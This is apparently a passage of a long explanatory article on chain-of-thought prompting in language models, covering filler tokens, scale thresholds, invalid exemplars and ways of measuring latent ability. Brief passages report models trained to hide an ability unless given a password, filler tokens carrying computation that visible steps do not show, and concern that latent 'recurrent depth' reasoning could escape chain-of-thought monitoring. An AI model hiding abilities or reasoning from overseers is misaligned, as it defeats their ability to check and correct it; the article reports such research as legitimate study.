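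Another version replaced the chain with a row of dots, one for each character in the equation. The dots give the network extra tokens to compute on without letting it write down a result. Scores were about the same as in direct answering, so extra computation alone didn't produce the gain in these models. Li and colleagues say their theory predicts this, because a dot carries no result back to the bottom layer. The test was somewhat uneven, however, because an equation is usually shorter than a full chain of thought, so the dots gave the model less extra computation than the sentences did.

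The last version put the reasoning after the answer, so it couldn't influence what the model had already answered. This tested whether worked solutions in the prompt help merely by leading the model to use relevant knowledge from pretraining. The exemplars still showed complete solutions, but the scores were again about the same as without any reasoning, so the benefit came from the steps the model wrote before its answer.

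The experiments don't show whether depth or local training data explains the improvement, since both explanations require the steps to come before the answer and contain real intermediate results. They are evidence against the idea that any extra tokens would improve the answer.

That idea later turned out to be right in special circumstances. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on a puzzle called 3SUM. Given a list of short rows of digits, the network had to determine whether any three rows add up to zero in every column, counting only the last digit of each sum. On lists of 12 rows, networks that received a string of dots before answering reached 100% accuracy, while those that answered immediately reached 66%, close to guessing, despite training for five times as many steps.

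Dots help here because the work can be done in parallel. The network can add up a different pair of items at each dot, and the next layer can then check, for all pairs at once, whether some third item completes the sum. Pfau and colleagues stress that a transformer with dots still can't solve anything outside TC⁰, so dots don't help with long games with five balls.

Learning to use the dots was also hard for the networks. Half of their training examples had dots, and the other half had chains of thought that spelled out the pair sums in a form that the dots could replace. Networks trained on dots alone reached only about 71% accuracy on a slightly longer version of the puzzle, no better than answering at once. Chains in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as they do in ordinary explanations, didn't teach the networks to use dots either.

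This explains why the dots failed in 2022 and why later models can give a different result. Nobody had trained LaMDA or PaLM to compute across meaningless tokens, and they were unlikely to learn it from ordinary text. Pfau and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with such tokens on common question sets. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) cites reports that filler tokens help more recent commercial frontier models solve problems that connect several facts. Its own experiments recover intermediate results from the internal numbers at the filler positions. A dot can therefore hold part of a calculation, which is one reason to doubt that visible steps always match the computation behind them.

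### Why small models gained nothing

Wei and colleagues found that written steps improved scores only in models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and lowered them in most models with fewer than 10 billion. The table gives their GSM8K results for direct answering, prompted with ordinary exemplars, and for written steps, prompted with worked exemplars. UL2 is another Google model.

| Model | Parameters | Direct answering | Written steps |
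|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 420 million | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| LaMDA | 2 billion | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| Text-davinci-002 | 175 billion (presumed) | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

The models differ in training as well as size, and the gaps between sizes are large, so 100 billion is a rough figure.

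In *NN Inner Monologue*, Branwen offers a simple account of the threshold. If a problem has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability P, and one mistake spoils the answer, then the chance of a correct answer is Pⁿ. With five steps, that chance is 59% when P is 90% and 95% when P is 99%. Branwen suggests that written steps help because they split the problem into easier parts, which raises P, and that a model answering directly might need to be more than ten times as large to improve as much.

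By the same formula, a weak model that gets each step right 50% of the time solves only 3% of five-step problems. Such a model gains nothing from splitting the problem up, because it can't reliably carry out the parts. The formula doesn't by itself explain why small models did worse with steps than without. Wei and colleagues report another cause. Small models often repeated themselves or never gave a final answer that the researchers could identify.

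The formula simplifies by assuming that all steps are equally hard, that mistakes are independent, and that any mistake makes the final answer wrong. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and found that 46% were nearly right, with one small slip such as a miscalculation or a missing step. These fit the formula well. The other 54% had serious errors of understanding or were incoherent, and counting steps makes little sense for them. Among 50 solutions with the right final number, two had reached it by chance.

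"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also examines 45 problems that a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters got wrong. The model misunderstood the question in 20 and left out a step in 18. In one problem, Tracy cuts a 4-foot wire into 6-inch pieces, and the smaller PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter PaLM first converted 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8. The larger model corrected a substantial share of each type of error, which suggests that scale improved several skills at once.

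Arithmetic was one of those skills, and its importance depended on the problems. Wei and colleagues had a program redo the calculations in the models' written steps. On GSM8K this added 1.7 to 3.5 percentage points, so most failures had other causes. On MAWPS, a collection of simpler word problems, it raised UL2's score with written steps from 19.1% to 42.7%, compared with 16.6% for direct answering. UL2, which has 20 billion parameters, had often written the right steps but miscalculated. Weak arithmetic therefore accounted for part of the size threshold on simpler problems, and a calculator could lower that threshold well below 100 billion parameters.

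### Emergent abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. By this definition, one cannot predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Emergence involves comparing models of different sizes, whereas a latent ability is one that a single model with fixed weights shows under some prompts but not under the usual one.

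Latent and emergent abilities are often confused because step-by-step prompting involves both. The largest GPT-3 scored much better on MultiArith with worked steps than without them, using the same weights, so the ability was latent in that model. The smaller versions showed almost no gain, so the ability was also emergent across the GPT-3 family. Gopher's jump on the reading exam was emergent but not latent, because it appeared under the usual test format.

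Some researchers doubt that such thresholds are real. As *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) recounts, Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that emergent abilities are a "mirage" created by the way researchers score their tests. Branwen's formula shows how this can happen when larger models get steadily better at single steps but the test counts only correct final answers to five-step problems.

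| Correct per step | Correct final answers |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

From each row to the next, accuracy on a single step rises by the same 10 points, but the gain in the right-hand column grows from 5 points for the first improvement to 26 for the last. Someone who saw only final answers might think the ability had appeared suddenly, although a test of single steps would have shown steady improvement beforehand.

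This is a good reason not to read a sharp threshold as a sudden change inside the network, but it is a weaker objection to the finding that size mattered. Wei and colleagues marked direct answers and written solutions in the same way, and written steps lowered the score of the 8-billion-parameter LaMDA while more than doubling that of the 137-billion-parameter one. A strict marking scheme can exaggerate the size of an effect, but it doesn't readily explain why the two models' scores moved in opposite directions.

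Some thresholds also remain when the metric changes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads* describes a retrieval task that a transformer can't solve unless it has a minimum number of layers. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that smoother metrics remove some reported jumps but not others. But a minimum number of layers probably doesn't explain the threshold in written reasoning, because writing out steps reduces the number of layers needed. In Li and colleagues' experiments, a single-layer network could do repeated squaring when it wrote down each result.

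Later models are the clearest evidence that the threshold of 100 billion parameters wasn't a fixed property of small networks. A study by He and colleagues tested open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that had been further trained on long written solutions. The tests were MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. Erasing the written steps before the final answer lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points, so the models must have solved more than half of the problems with the steps intact. In 2022, by contrast, an 8-billion-parameter LaMDA did worse on primary-school arithmetic when it wrote out its steps. The threshold described models trained mostly to continue ordinary text, in which worked solutions are a small part.

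### What current models do without written steps

The same experiment suggests that today's models can do little without a chain of thought. Without one, the open reasoning models lost at least 52 points and had few correct answers left. When the researchers kept only the first part of a chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, but shuffling the individual tokens was as damaging as erasing the whole chain, presumably because it broke up the statements of the results.

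These losses probably overstate how much such models need the steps. Their developers trained them to reason in the chain before answering, and a model trained to answer immediately might do better than one whose chain has been removed. Nobody knows the best possible score for direct answering on AIME, so the experiment can't distinguish what a model cannot do in one pass from what these models never learned to do in one pass. The largest of them is also much smaller than GPT-3, and the leading commercial models, which do seem to benefit from filler tokens, may manage considerably more without written steps.

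Developers have also looked for ways to add depth without adding text. In *The Latent Space*, a survey of this research, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that every written token requires a full forward pass and that many tokens in a chain of thought only keep the sentences grammatical. One alternative is to send the network's internal numbers through some of its layers several times before it outputs a token, so that a result can go back to a lower layer without the model writing it down.

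According to the news site The Information, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, new in September 2026, uses a technique of this kind called "recurrent depth". TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), repeated the claim and added that Astra's use of the technique appears to be limited. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, fears that developers will extend it until models reason almost entirely without visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that being able to monitor the chain of thought remains a core goal of the company's research.

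How far such loops could replace written steps depends on how many are run. He and colleagues prove that a transformer run a fixed number of times has the same limit as a single pass, because the total depth still doesn't grow with the problem. Ten loops would multiply the depth by ten at most, which may be enough for school arithmetic. For games of any length with five balls, the number of loops would have to grow with the number of swaps, as the number of written steps does.

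## Whether the ability was already in the model

Kojima and colleagues took their results as a sign of "untapped and understudied" abilities in large models. They advised researchers to look for such abilities before building training sets or writing exemplars. Their conclusion rests on an argument with three premises:

1. The model's weights did not change.
2. The prompt contained no information about how to solve the problem.
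3. The model solved more multi-step problems with the prompt than without it.

If an ability can come only from the weights or from the prompt, and the prompt didn't supply it, then it was already in the model.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) says a model has an ability if its average score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays clearly above a baseline even when the wording changes slightly. The ability is latent if it can be brought out by prompting or by steering (adjusting the network's internal numbers while it runs), and absent if the model would need further training. Averages matter because a single answer is weak evidence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) notes that one wrong answer may come from ambiguous wording or from a program that misreads the output.

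An average over prompts depends on which prompts are included. Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002 on MultiArith with nine phrases that encourage reasoning. Scores ranged from 45.7% to 78.7%, with a mean of 67%, compared with 17.7% for the bare question. The model had the ability if judged by its scores with the phrases, but mostly lacked it if judged by its score on the bare question. Treating the phrases as the better test is reasonable only if they don't supply something the model lacked.

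### The same weights, with room to write

The weights were the same in each comparison, but a model that writes steps does more computation and can store intermediate results in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) compares the written tokens to variables, the named places where a program stores values.

Suppose a woman can multiply 24 by 42 only with pencil and paper. She writes 24 × 40 = 960 and 24 × 2 = 48, and adds them to get 1,008. Most people would say that she can multiply. The paper does no arithmetic, and it wouldn't help someone who had never learned the multiplication tables. The same holds for language models. Room to write out steps helped the largest LaMDA model on GSM8K but not the smaller ones. All of them had the same room to write, so the difference came from the networks.

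Someone could reply that the woman is stuck without the paper, so the ability belongs to her and the paper together. Experiments by He and colleagues support this view, because erasing the written steps removed most of their models' accuracy. The answer to a long problem may not exist anywhere in the network until the model has written most of the steps.

The two sides are talking about different abilities. A person may be able to multiply on paper but not in their head. Direct answering tests something like mental arithmetic, while step-by-step prompting tests something like written arithmetic. The argument that the ability was already in the model therefore shows at most that GPT-3 could already solve the problems in writing, not that it could have solved them in a single pass.

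Cobbe and colleagues' calculator and verifier did part of the work for the network, rather than only giving it space to write. Kojima and colleagues used less help. After the model had written its steps, they added the words "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and a program took the first number that followed. This mainly extracts a result the model has already reached.

### Exemplars with invalid reasoning

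Worked examples make this harder to judge, because they contain solutions to similar problems and a model might learn the method from them. If it does, examples with bad reasoning should make it reason badly.

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested this by rewriting the steps in Wei and colleagues' exemplars by hand. In one, Leah has 32 chocolates and her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version works out that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 and 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that appears nowhere in the question, to get 39.

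They also made versions with the steps in the wrong order, and versions with steps that came from another problem. In one of these, the answer to the chocolate question is about how long Patricia's hair needs to grow, and uses different numbers. Text-davinci-002 then answered 800 GSM8K problems with each set of exemplars.

| Exemplars in the prompt | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No steps | 15.4% |
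| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Numbers and sentences in the wrong order | 23.1% |
| Steps about another problem | 11.0% |

When the exemplars in the prompt had invalid steps, the model kept 81% of the score it reached with valid ones. It kept 73% of the improvement over the 15.4% it scored without steps. When its final answer was right, the steps leading to it were almost always valid too. No exemplar contained a valid solution, so the model can't have copied its method from the prompt.

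Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had gained most of this ability in pretraining and that exemplars mainly set the form of the output. The finding also holds for stronger models. In *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), ChatGPT scored 79.2% and GPT-4 scored 89.5% on GSM8K with invalid exemplars, barely different from their scores with valid ones.

Valid steps still helped. On 196 of the 800 problems, only one of the two prompts led to a correct answer. It was the prompt with valid exemplars on 134 of these and the one with invalid exemplars on 62, a split too uneven to put down to chance. The invalid exemplars also weren't entirely wrong. In the chocolate example, each separate calculation is correct, the first one uses numbers from the question, and the final answer is right, so a model could still learn useful patterns from it.

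Text-davinci-002's results also can't confidently be attributed to pretraining alone, because OpenAI had fine-tuned it on data that outsiders couldn't see. PaLM, which had no such fine-tuning, is better evidence. Wang and colleagues also counted how many of the necessary intermediate results appeared in the models' solutions, and every model they tested, including PaLM, kept over 90% of its performance on this measure.

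The exemplars clearly influenced the model. When their steps had nothing to do with the question, the model did worse than with no steps at all. In 15 of 20 such solutions that the researchers read, it wrote about things the question didn't mention, often cats and dogs. So the model imitated exemplars that ignored the question but not exemplars that reasoned badly, possibly because a bad step about the objects in the question still looks much like an ordinary solution.

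Later models can also take steps from a worked exemplar, not only its format. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a reasoning model that was given a worked problem about arranging the digits 1 to 8, whose solution splits them into two groups that each add up to around 18. The model carried this step over to a different problem about the same digits and divisibility by 22 and ignored the requirement that the last digit be even, so copying the step did harm.

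### Exemplars from an unrelated task

Kojima and colleagues put worked exemplars from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test with questions such as where a well-used toy car is likely to be, before arithmetic problems from MultiArith. The reasoning in the exemplars was sound but on the wrong subject, and text-davinci-002 scored 27.0%. It scored 88.2% with worked exemplars from arithmetic, and 78.7% with the trigger phrase and no exemplars.

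The large effect of the exemplars' subject suggests that they do more than trigger a general habit of reasoning. But part of the loss may come from answer format, since the CommonsenseQA exemplars end in a letter and MultiArith asks for a number. Kojima and colleagues also tried the same exemplars on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems that is multiple-choice like CommonsenseQA. The score rose from 22.4% to 31.9%, compared with 39.0% for matched exemplars. They took this as evidence that format matters.

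The comparison is weaker than it looks because the unrelated exemplars added almost the same amount on both benchmarks, 9.5 percentage points on AQUA-RAT and 9.3 on MultiArith. They did better on AQUA-RAT only as a share of the gain from matched exemplars, which was 16.6 points there and 70.5 on MultiArith.

### Exemplars as a way to identify the task

Some researchers explain these results by saying that exemplars show the model which of many familiar tasks the user wants. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, put this in mathematical form. They assume that every text in pretraining belongs to some task θ, and that the model has learned what solutions to each task look like. Faced with a prompt, the model in effect averages over the tasks that might be meant:

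P(answer | prompt) = Σ_θ P(answer | question, θ) × P(θ | prompt)

The last factor is the probability of each task, given the exemplars and the question. In one example, the task is to double a country's telephone code. One exemplar says that the US has code 1, so the answer is 2. When asked about Japan, GPT-3.5 wrote that the code is 81 and the answer is 162. The exemplars never mention Japan's code, so that knowledge came from the model's weights. GPT-3.5 failed when the exemplars gave only the countries and the final numbers.

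Hu and colleagues prove that the error from misidentifying the task shrinks exponentially as exemplars are added. Suppose there are only two possible tasks, equally likely at first, and each exemplar is four times as probable under the right task as under the wrong one. The probability of the wrong task is then 1/5 after one exemplar, 1/17 after two and 1/257 after four. This is consistent with a handful of exemplars achieving what takes thousands of examples with fine-tuning.

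The theory fits the experiments loosely. Exemplars about toy cars point to the wrong task, while exemplars with a faulty step about chocolates still point to school arithmetic. But the theorems don't strictly cover invalid exemplars, because a faulty step would be improbable under any task the model had learned from correct solutions.

There is also some evidence against the theory. If a predictor averaged over tasks in this way, shuffling the exemplars shouldn't change its answer much. Falck and colleagues reported in 2024 that GPT-3.5 and other commercial models violate a condition of this kind. Hu and colleagues respond that their theorems concern models pretrained on the kind of data they assume, and commercial models may not have been. On this view the evidence doesn't refute the theorems, but how well they describe GPT-3 remains an open question.

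### What the trigger phrase adds

The trigger phrase, "Let's think step by step", avoids most of these difficulties. It contains no solved problem and no numbers, and Kojima and colleagues used it unchanged on 12 test sets. It doesn't mention names or letters either, yet it raised text-davinci-002's score from 0.2% to 57.6% when the model had to join the last letters of four names.

The prompt may not even need to tell the model to think. On MultiArith, the word "First," gave 77.3% accuracy, almost as much as the full phrase, probably because text that begins this way usually continues with a series of steps. Adding other words made little difference. "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5% and "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8%, both close to the 17.7% for no phrase.

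The trigger phrase contains a little information about how to solve the problem, since working in steps is a strategy. But it doesn't specify which numbers to combine or in what order, so it helps only a model that can already carry out the steps. The five small models that Kojima and colleagues tested gained nothing from it. The claim that the prompt contained no information about how to solve the problem is therefore nearly true for the trigger phrase, but only partly true for worked examples.

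### What a higher score can show

Higher scores mean more of the final answers matched the correct ones. Some of that gain may come from answers that are easier for the marking program to parse. A model's score under one prompt also may not be the best it can do, since a prompt nobody has tried might work better.

Low scores are even harder to interpret. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can look identical when a model answers without help. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, to test methods for finding hidden abilities. Their work shows that a model can have an ability that doesn't show up in its usual score. But GPT-3's developers did not deliberately hide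 any abilities, so the claim that it could already reason needs separate evidence.

### Chains of thought without a prompt

Some of that evidence comes from less likely tokens, which models don't normally output. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) gave each model a question with no exemplars or trigger phrase, took the ten most likely first tokens of the answer, and let the model continue normally from each.

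One question was whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or odd year. Google's PaLM-2 answered odd when it started from its most likely first token. When it started from the fourth most likely, it wrote the year, 1964, and then correctly called it even. In a GSM8K problem about the price of 16 glasses, starting from the tenth most likely token led to a full, correct solution.

To choose among the ten answers without knowing which was right, they measured how far the probability of each token in an answer exceeded that of the next most likely token, and picked the answer with the largest average gap. On the first 100 GSM8K problems, 88% of the answers picked this way came after a chain of thought. The table gives results for two base models, PaLM-2 and the small open model Mistral-7B.

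| Method on GSM8K | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2, largest size |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely token throughout | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Majority vote over ten random samples | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Ten first tokens, most confident answer | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Trigger phrase | 17.5% | 75.1% |

Nobody told the models to write steps, and the rule for choosing answers used only the models' own probabilities. This is strong evidence that chains of thought were already among the models' likely continuations, though not the usual ones. Random sampling added only a few points, because the first token nearly always led to a direct answer.

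The method worked less well on longer artificial problems. On problems where two people might flip a coin, it raised PaLM-2's score from 70% to 94%, but with four people the score rose only from 48% to 55%, close to guessing. The model wrote out the flips but lost track of which side was up. Wang and Zhou say that worked exemplars play a "teaching" role in tasks like this, because the model copies their format for recording the state after each step. But text-davinci-002 scored about 90% on four flips with only the trigger phrase, so the need for exemplars may depend on the model.

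Both base models date from 2023, when step-by-step prompting was already well known, so their training text may have included examples of it. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining can leave chains of thought among a model's less likely outputs, but it does not show that this had happened in the 2020 version of GPT-3.

### Hard cases for the definition

The definition of a latent ability is too broad if taken literally, because it sets no limit on the prompt or on the number of attempts.

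If a prompt says that the answer is 39, almost any model can repeat it with no change to its weights, so a correct answer doesn't always show that the ability was already in the model. A simple check is to keep the prompt and change the question. The solution to one problem doesn't help with the next, while the trigger phrase helped across 600 MultiArith problems. Full instructions for long multiplication fall in between. They work for any pair of numbers, but the prompt supplies the method and the model only has to follow it.

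Or a model might produce the right answer once in a million samples. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, known as pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p is one in a million, a million attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. But if the answer is a whole number below 1,000, random guessing succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so the model does far worse than chance. A correct 50-line proof that turned up once in a million samples would be much more impressive, because random text would essentially never produce one, though someone would still have to recognise it among 999,999 failures. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates reliable ability from lucky guesses with two thresholds. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible, and above the higher one, it is dependable. A success rate of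 one in a million could fall below both thresholds or between them, depending on where the researchers set the lower one. The dispute over what reinforcement learning adds to a model is largely about such rare successes.

An ability can also appear after fine-tuning on ten examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the argument no longer applies as stated, but ten examples can't teach much. Donoway and colleagues compare teaching to collecting a set of coupons. If a skill has ten parts and each random example shows one of them, a learner needs about 29 examples on average to see them all. A model that has the whole skill after ten examples probably had most of the parts before fine-tuning.

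A single example can still make a large difference by showing which response the user wants. The reply to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem", and one example may be enough to show which kind of reply is wanted. If only one of 1,024 possible rules fits the example, it removes 10 bits of uncertainty, and the model can then apply a rule it already had.

### Measuring how latent an ability is

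These cases suggest that abilities can be latent to different degrees. The more information, sampling or training a model needs to show an ability, the more latent that ability is.

Information is the easiest of the three to compare across methods. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, ask how short a computer program can be if it has access to a model's weights and must reach a given score. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or new weights, all of which count towards its length. They write the measure as

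C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on task T with access to weights θ

A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to bring Olmo3-32B, an open base model, to 72.2% on GSM8K. By comparison, the prompt "Let's think step by step" is 24 characters, or 192 bits in ordinary computer text. To check how much of the score came from pretraining, the researchers also tested the smaller Olmo3-7B before and after pretraining. It never got above 1.1% with random weights, however long the program, but reached 67.6% after pretraining.

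Some gains require much larger programs. SmolLM3, a base model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best score on GSM8K only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. That is larger than any user's prompt, so such an ability can hardly be called latent. After its developers trained SmolLM3 further to follow instructions and reason, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved its score little more than shorter ones did. That later training included some of the GSM8K training problems, which may account for part of the change.

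Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues can give only upper limits. The measure also ignores running time. A very short program can have a model make a million attempts at each problem, so the number of samples has to be counted separately. Wang and Zhou needed ten continuations per question to find most of the reasoning chains. An ability that appears within ten attempts is much closer to ordinary use than one that takes a million, provided that the method for picking the right attempt doesn't itself contain the answer.

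For training, the number of examples is a rough guide, but an example that repeats what the model already predicts adds nothing. Donoway and colleagues therefore count bits. The cost of an answer is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it, so a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and 1/1,024 costs 10. Their measure, excess description length, adds up how much more each training answer cost when the model first saw it than an average new answer costs after training:

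EDL = Σᵢ (cost of answer i when first seen − average cost of a new answer after training)

Suppose that the first of ten training answers takes 10 bits to encode, the other nine take 1 bit each, and new answers take 1 bit each after training. The total excess over 1 bit per answer is 9 bits, all from the first example, as one would expect if that example merely identified a familiar task. When a model has to learn something new, the bits per answer fall more slowly and the total excess is usually larger. A quick early drop can also mean that the model has only learned the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

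These patterns are derived from simplified cases, but some experiments agree with them. *Bits That Count* uses the same measure and reports that a few bits in a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance. According to *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance that a pretrained model lacks.

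### Which reading fits which result

"Already in the model" can mean that the trained model was able to write a sound solution, but the usual prompt didn't lead it to start one. In a weaker sense, it can mean that the model could already do each step separately, but connected the steps only by writing them out. The rival explanation is that the prompt taught the model the method. These explanations can be true together, and different results favour different ones.

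| Result | Reading that fits best |
|---|---|
| Chains of thought among the ten likeliest first tokens | Unexpressed |
| "First," or the trigger phrase raises MultiArith scores | Unexpressed ability to write solutions; each answer assembled at run time |
| Erasing the written steps destroys accuracy | Assembled at run time |
| Invalid exemplars keep 73% of the gain on GSM8K | Mostly unexpressed; the exemplars identify the task |
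| Valid exemplars add nine more points | Partly taught, or a clearer identification of the task |
| PaLM-2 needs exemplars to keep track of longer artificial problems | Taught in the prompt |

The original GPT-3 is the hardest model to classify, although it best fits the account of an ability discovered after release. Its gain from the trigger phrase on MultiArith is hard to explain as teaching. Worked exemplars added another 25 points, either by teaching the model or by making the task clearer. A test with invalid exemplars might distinguish these explanations. Wang and colleagues tried the original model in preliminary runs, but on their harder problems worked exemplars helped it little more than ordinary ones, and they used text-davinci-002 for the study instead.

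## Whether what improved was reasoning

People who call the 2022 finding a discovery of reasoning usually mean that a model gets more answers right when it writes out steps, that its method also works on new problems, and that the written steps produce the answer. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. For example, a model that had memorised the solutions to a test would get more answers right by writing them out, but it would fail on problems it had never seen.

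### Where written steps raise scores

Most of the tests in the 2022 papers were arithmetic problems or small puzzles. To find out how far the gains extend, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared step-by-step prompting with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. The average gain was 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as coin flips or sorting words), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other kinds of task, the average score was 56.1 without steps and 56.8 with them.

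They then ran 14 models on 20 test sets and found the same pattern. Written steps added as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, but almost nothing on commonsense questions, such as where on a river you could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in either the question or the model's response.

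One exception was StrategyQA, a set of questions designed to require several steps. Few of its questions involve mathematics, but 10 of the 14 models improved on it.

In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, but she has overstated the number by 20%. The plan is to find a number that gives 48 when multiplied by 1.2, and carrying it out means dividing 48 by 1.2 to get 40. Sprague and colleagues had models write such plans as short programs. The model then either answered immediately, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to software that ran it. For many models and test sets, the plan alone accounted for little of the gain. Working through it helped much more, and running the program usually gave the best results.

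This fits the earlier explanation that written steps help most when each result depends on the one before. It also makes "reasoning" too broad a name for what improved, since most of the gain was in calculation and in keeping track of intermediate results. But models may still be able to reason about commonsense questions even though written steps didn't improve their answers. Many of these questions need only one step, and people can answer them without writing anything down.

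Writing out steps makes models' answers worse on some tasks. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose six tasks at which people do worse when they think in words. In one, a model sees 15 strings of letters that follow hidden rules and must decide whether a new string follows them too. Writing out steps lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 87.5% to 64.4%, where guessing would give 50%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 57.7% on a sample of these problems, while GPT-4o without steps scored 94.0%. That gap is weaker evidence because the two models may differ in other ways.

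In another task, the model learned labels for ten vehicles and received feedback after every guess. One feature predicted the label for eight of the vehicles, while the licence plate identified each vehicle exactly. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly and 12.5 when it wrote out steps. With steps, it tended to settle on the rule that worked for eight vehicles and miss the two exceptions. The disadvantage of writing out steps disappeared when a strongly worded prompt told the model to match licence plates.

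Step-by-step prompting also made all six image-reading models worse at recognising faces, but its effects on the other three tasks were mixed. GPT-4o became much better at spotting contradictions between sentences, with accuracy rising from 53.2% to 93.9% on one set. Liu and colleagues had looked for tasks where step-by-step prompting might hurt, so their results don't show how common such tasks are.

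Newer models have similar limits. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, an open model whose reasoning mode users can switch off, on tasks about individual letters, such as recognising palindromes. Given four examples, the model scored 95.2% with the mode off and 88.6% with it on. For Gemma4-31B, another open model, the mode made essentially no difference on the easiest of these tasks. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended reasoning helped with questions about what people mean in social situations but hurt on some questions about everyday physics, where the model's first answer was sometimes right.

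Models often do worse when they write longer chains of reasoning, but this may be because they write more when a question is difficult. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides better evidence from questions about what other people know or believe. Models also failed more often on these questions when they reasoned at length, and limiting the length reduced the failures, so the extra text itself caused some of the harm.

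### Problems longer than the examples

A model that has learned a procedure should be able to apply it to longer problems of the same kind. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested this with Blocksworld, a standard planning exercise about rearranging blocks. In the simplest version, every block starts on the table and the model must build one stack in a given order. It only has to find the bottom block and then add the others one at a time. The examples in the prompt showed stacks of two or three blocks, and the test problems asked for stacks of 3 to 20.

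GPT-4 solved 3.8% of 261 stacking problems when given only the question, and 5.0% when the trigger phrase was added. Worked examples written specifically for these problems raised the score to 59.3%, but accuracy fell sharply as the stacks grew taller. The researchers conclude that the model was matching patterns in the examples and had not learned the procedure they demonstrated.

Their scores don't fully support their further argument that only the most narrowly written exemplars produced a large gain. A more general prompt, which showed how to solve any Blocksworld problem by taking all the stacks apart and rebuilding them, brought GPT-4 to 51.3%. Claude 3 Opus scored 37.1% with this prompt and 24.5% with the narrow one.

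The two puzzles from the 2022 papers gave different results. GPT-4 Turbo, prompted with Wei and colleagues' exemplars, made no mistakes on problems with one to four coin flips, and its accuracy didn't fall below 90% until there were 31. In last-letter concatenation, its score fell back to the level of direct answering as the lists got longer. The answers still tended to contain the right letters, but in the wrong order or number.

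Branwen's formula implies that small errors alone could make most long solutions wrong even when the procedure is right. Stechly and colleagues tried to rule this out for arithmetic. Their problems used one-digit numbers, and every intermediate result also had one digit, so only 118 different calculations could occur. Every model they checked got all 118 right, yet GPT-4 Turbo failed on long expressions. They infer that it failed because of its procedure, not accumulated error.

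The inference has a gap because the test of single calculations doesn't check whether a model can find the innermost bracket in a long expression or copy the rest correctly after each calculation. The model can make mistakes at either step.

These experiments are good evidence that exemplars did not teach the models a procedure that worked on problems of any length. They are weaker evidence on whether the models already had the ability. On the view that they did, exemplars mainly show a model which task the user wants, as the results with invalid reasoning suggested, so there is little reason to expect three short examples to teach it much.

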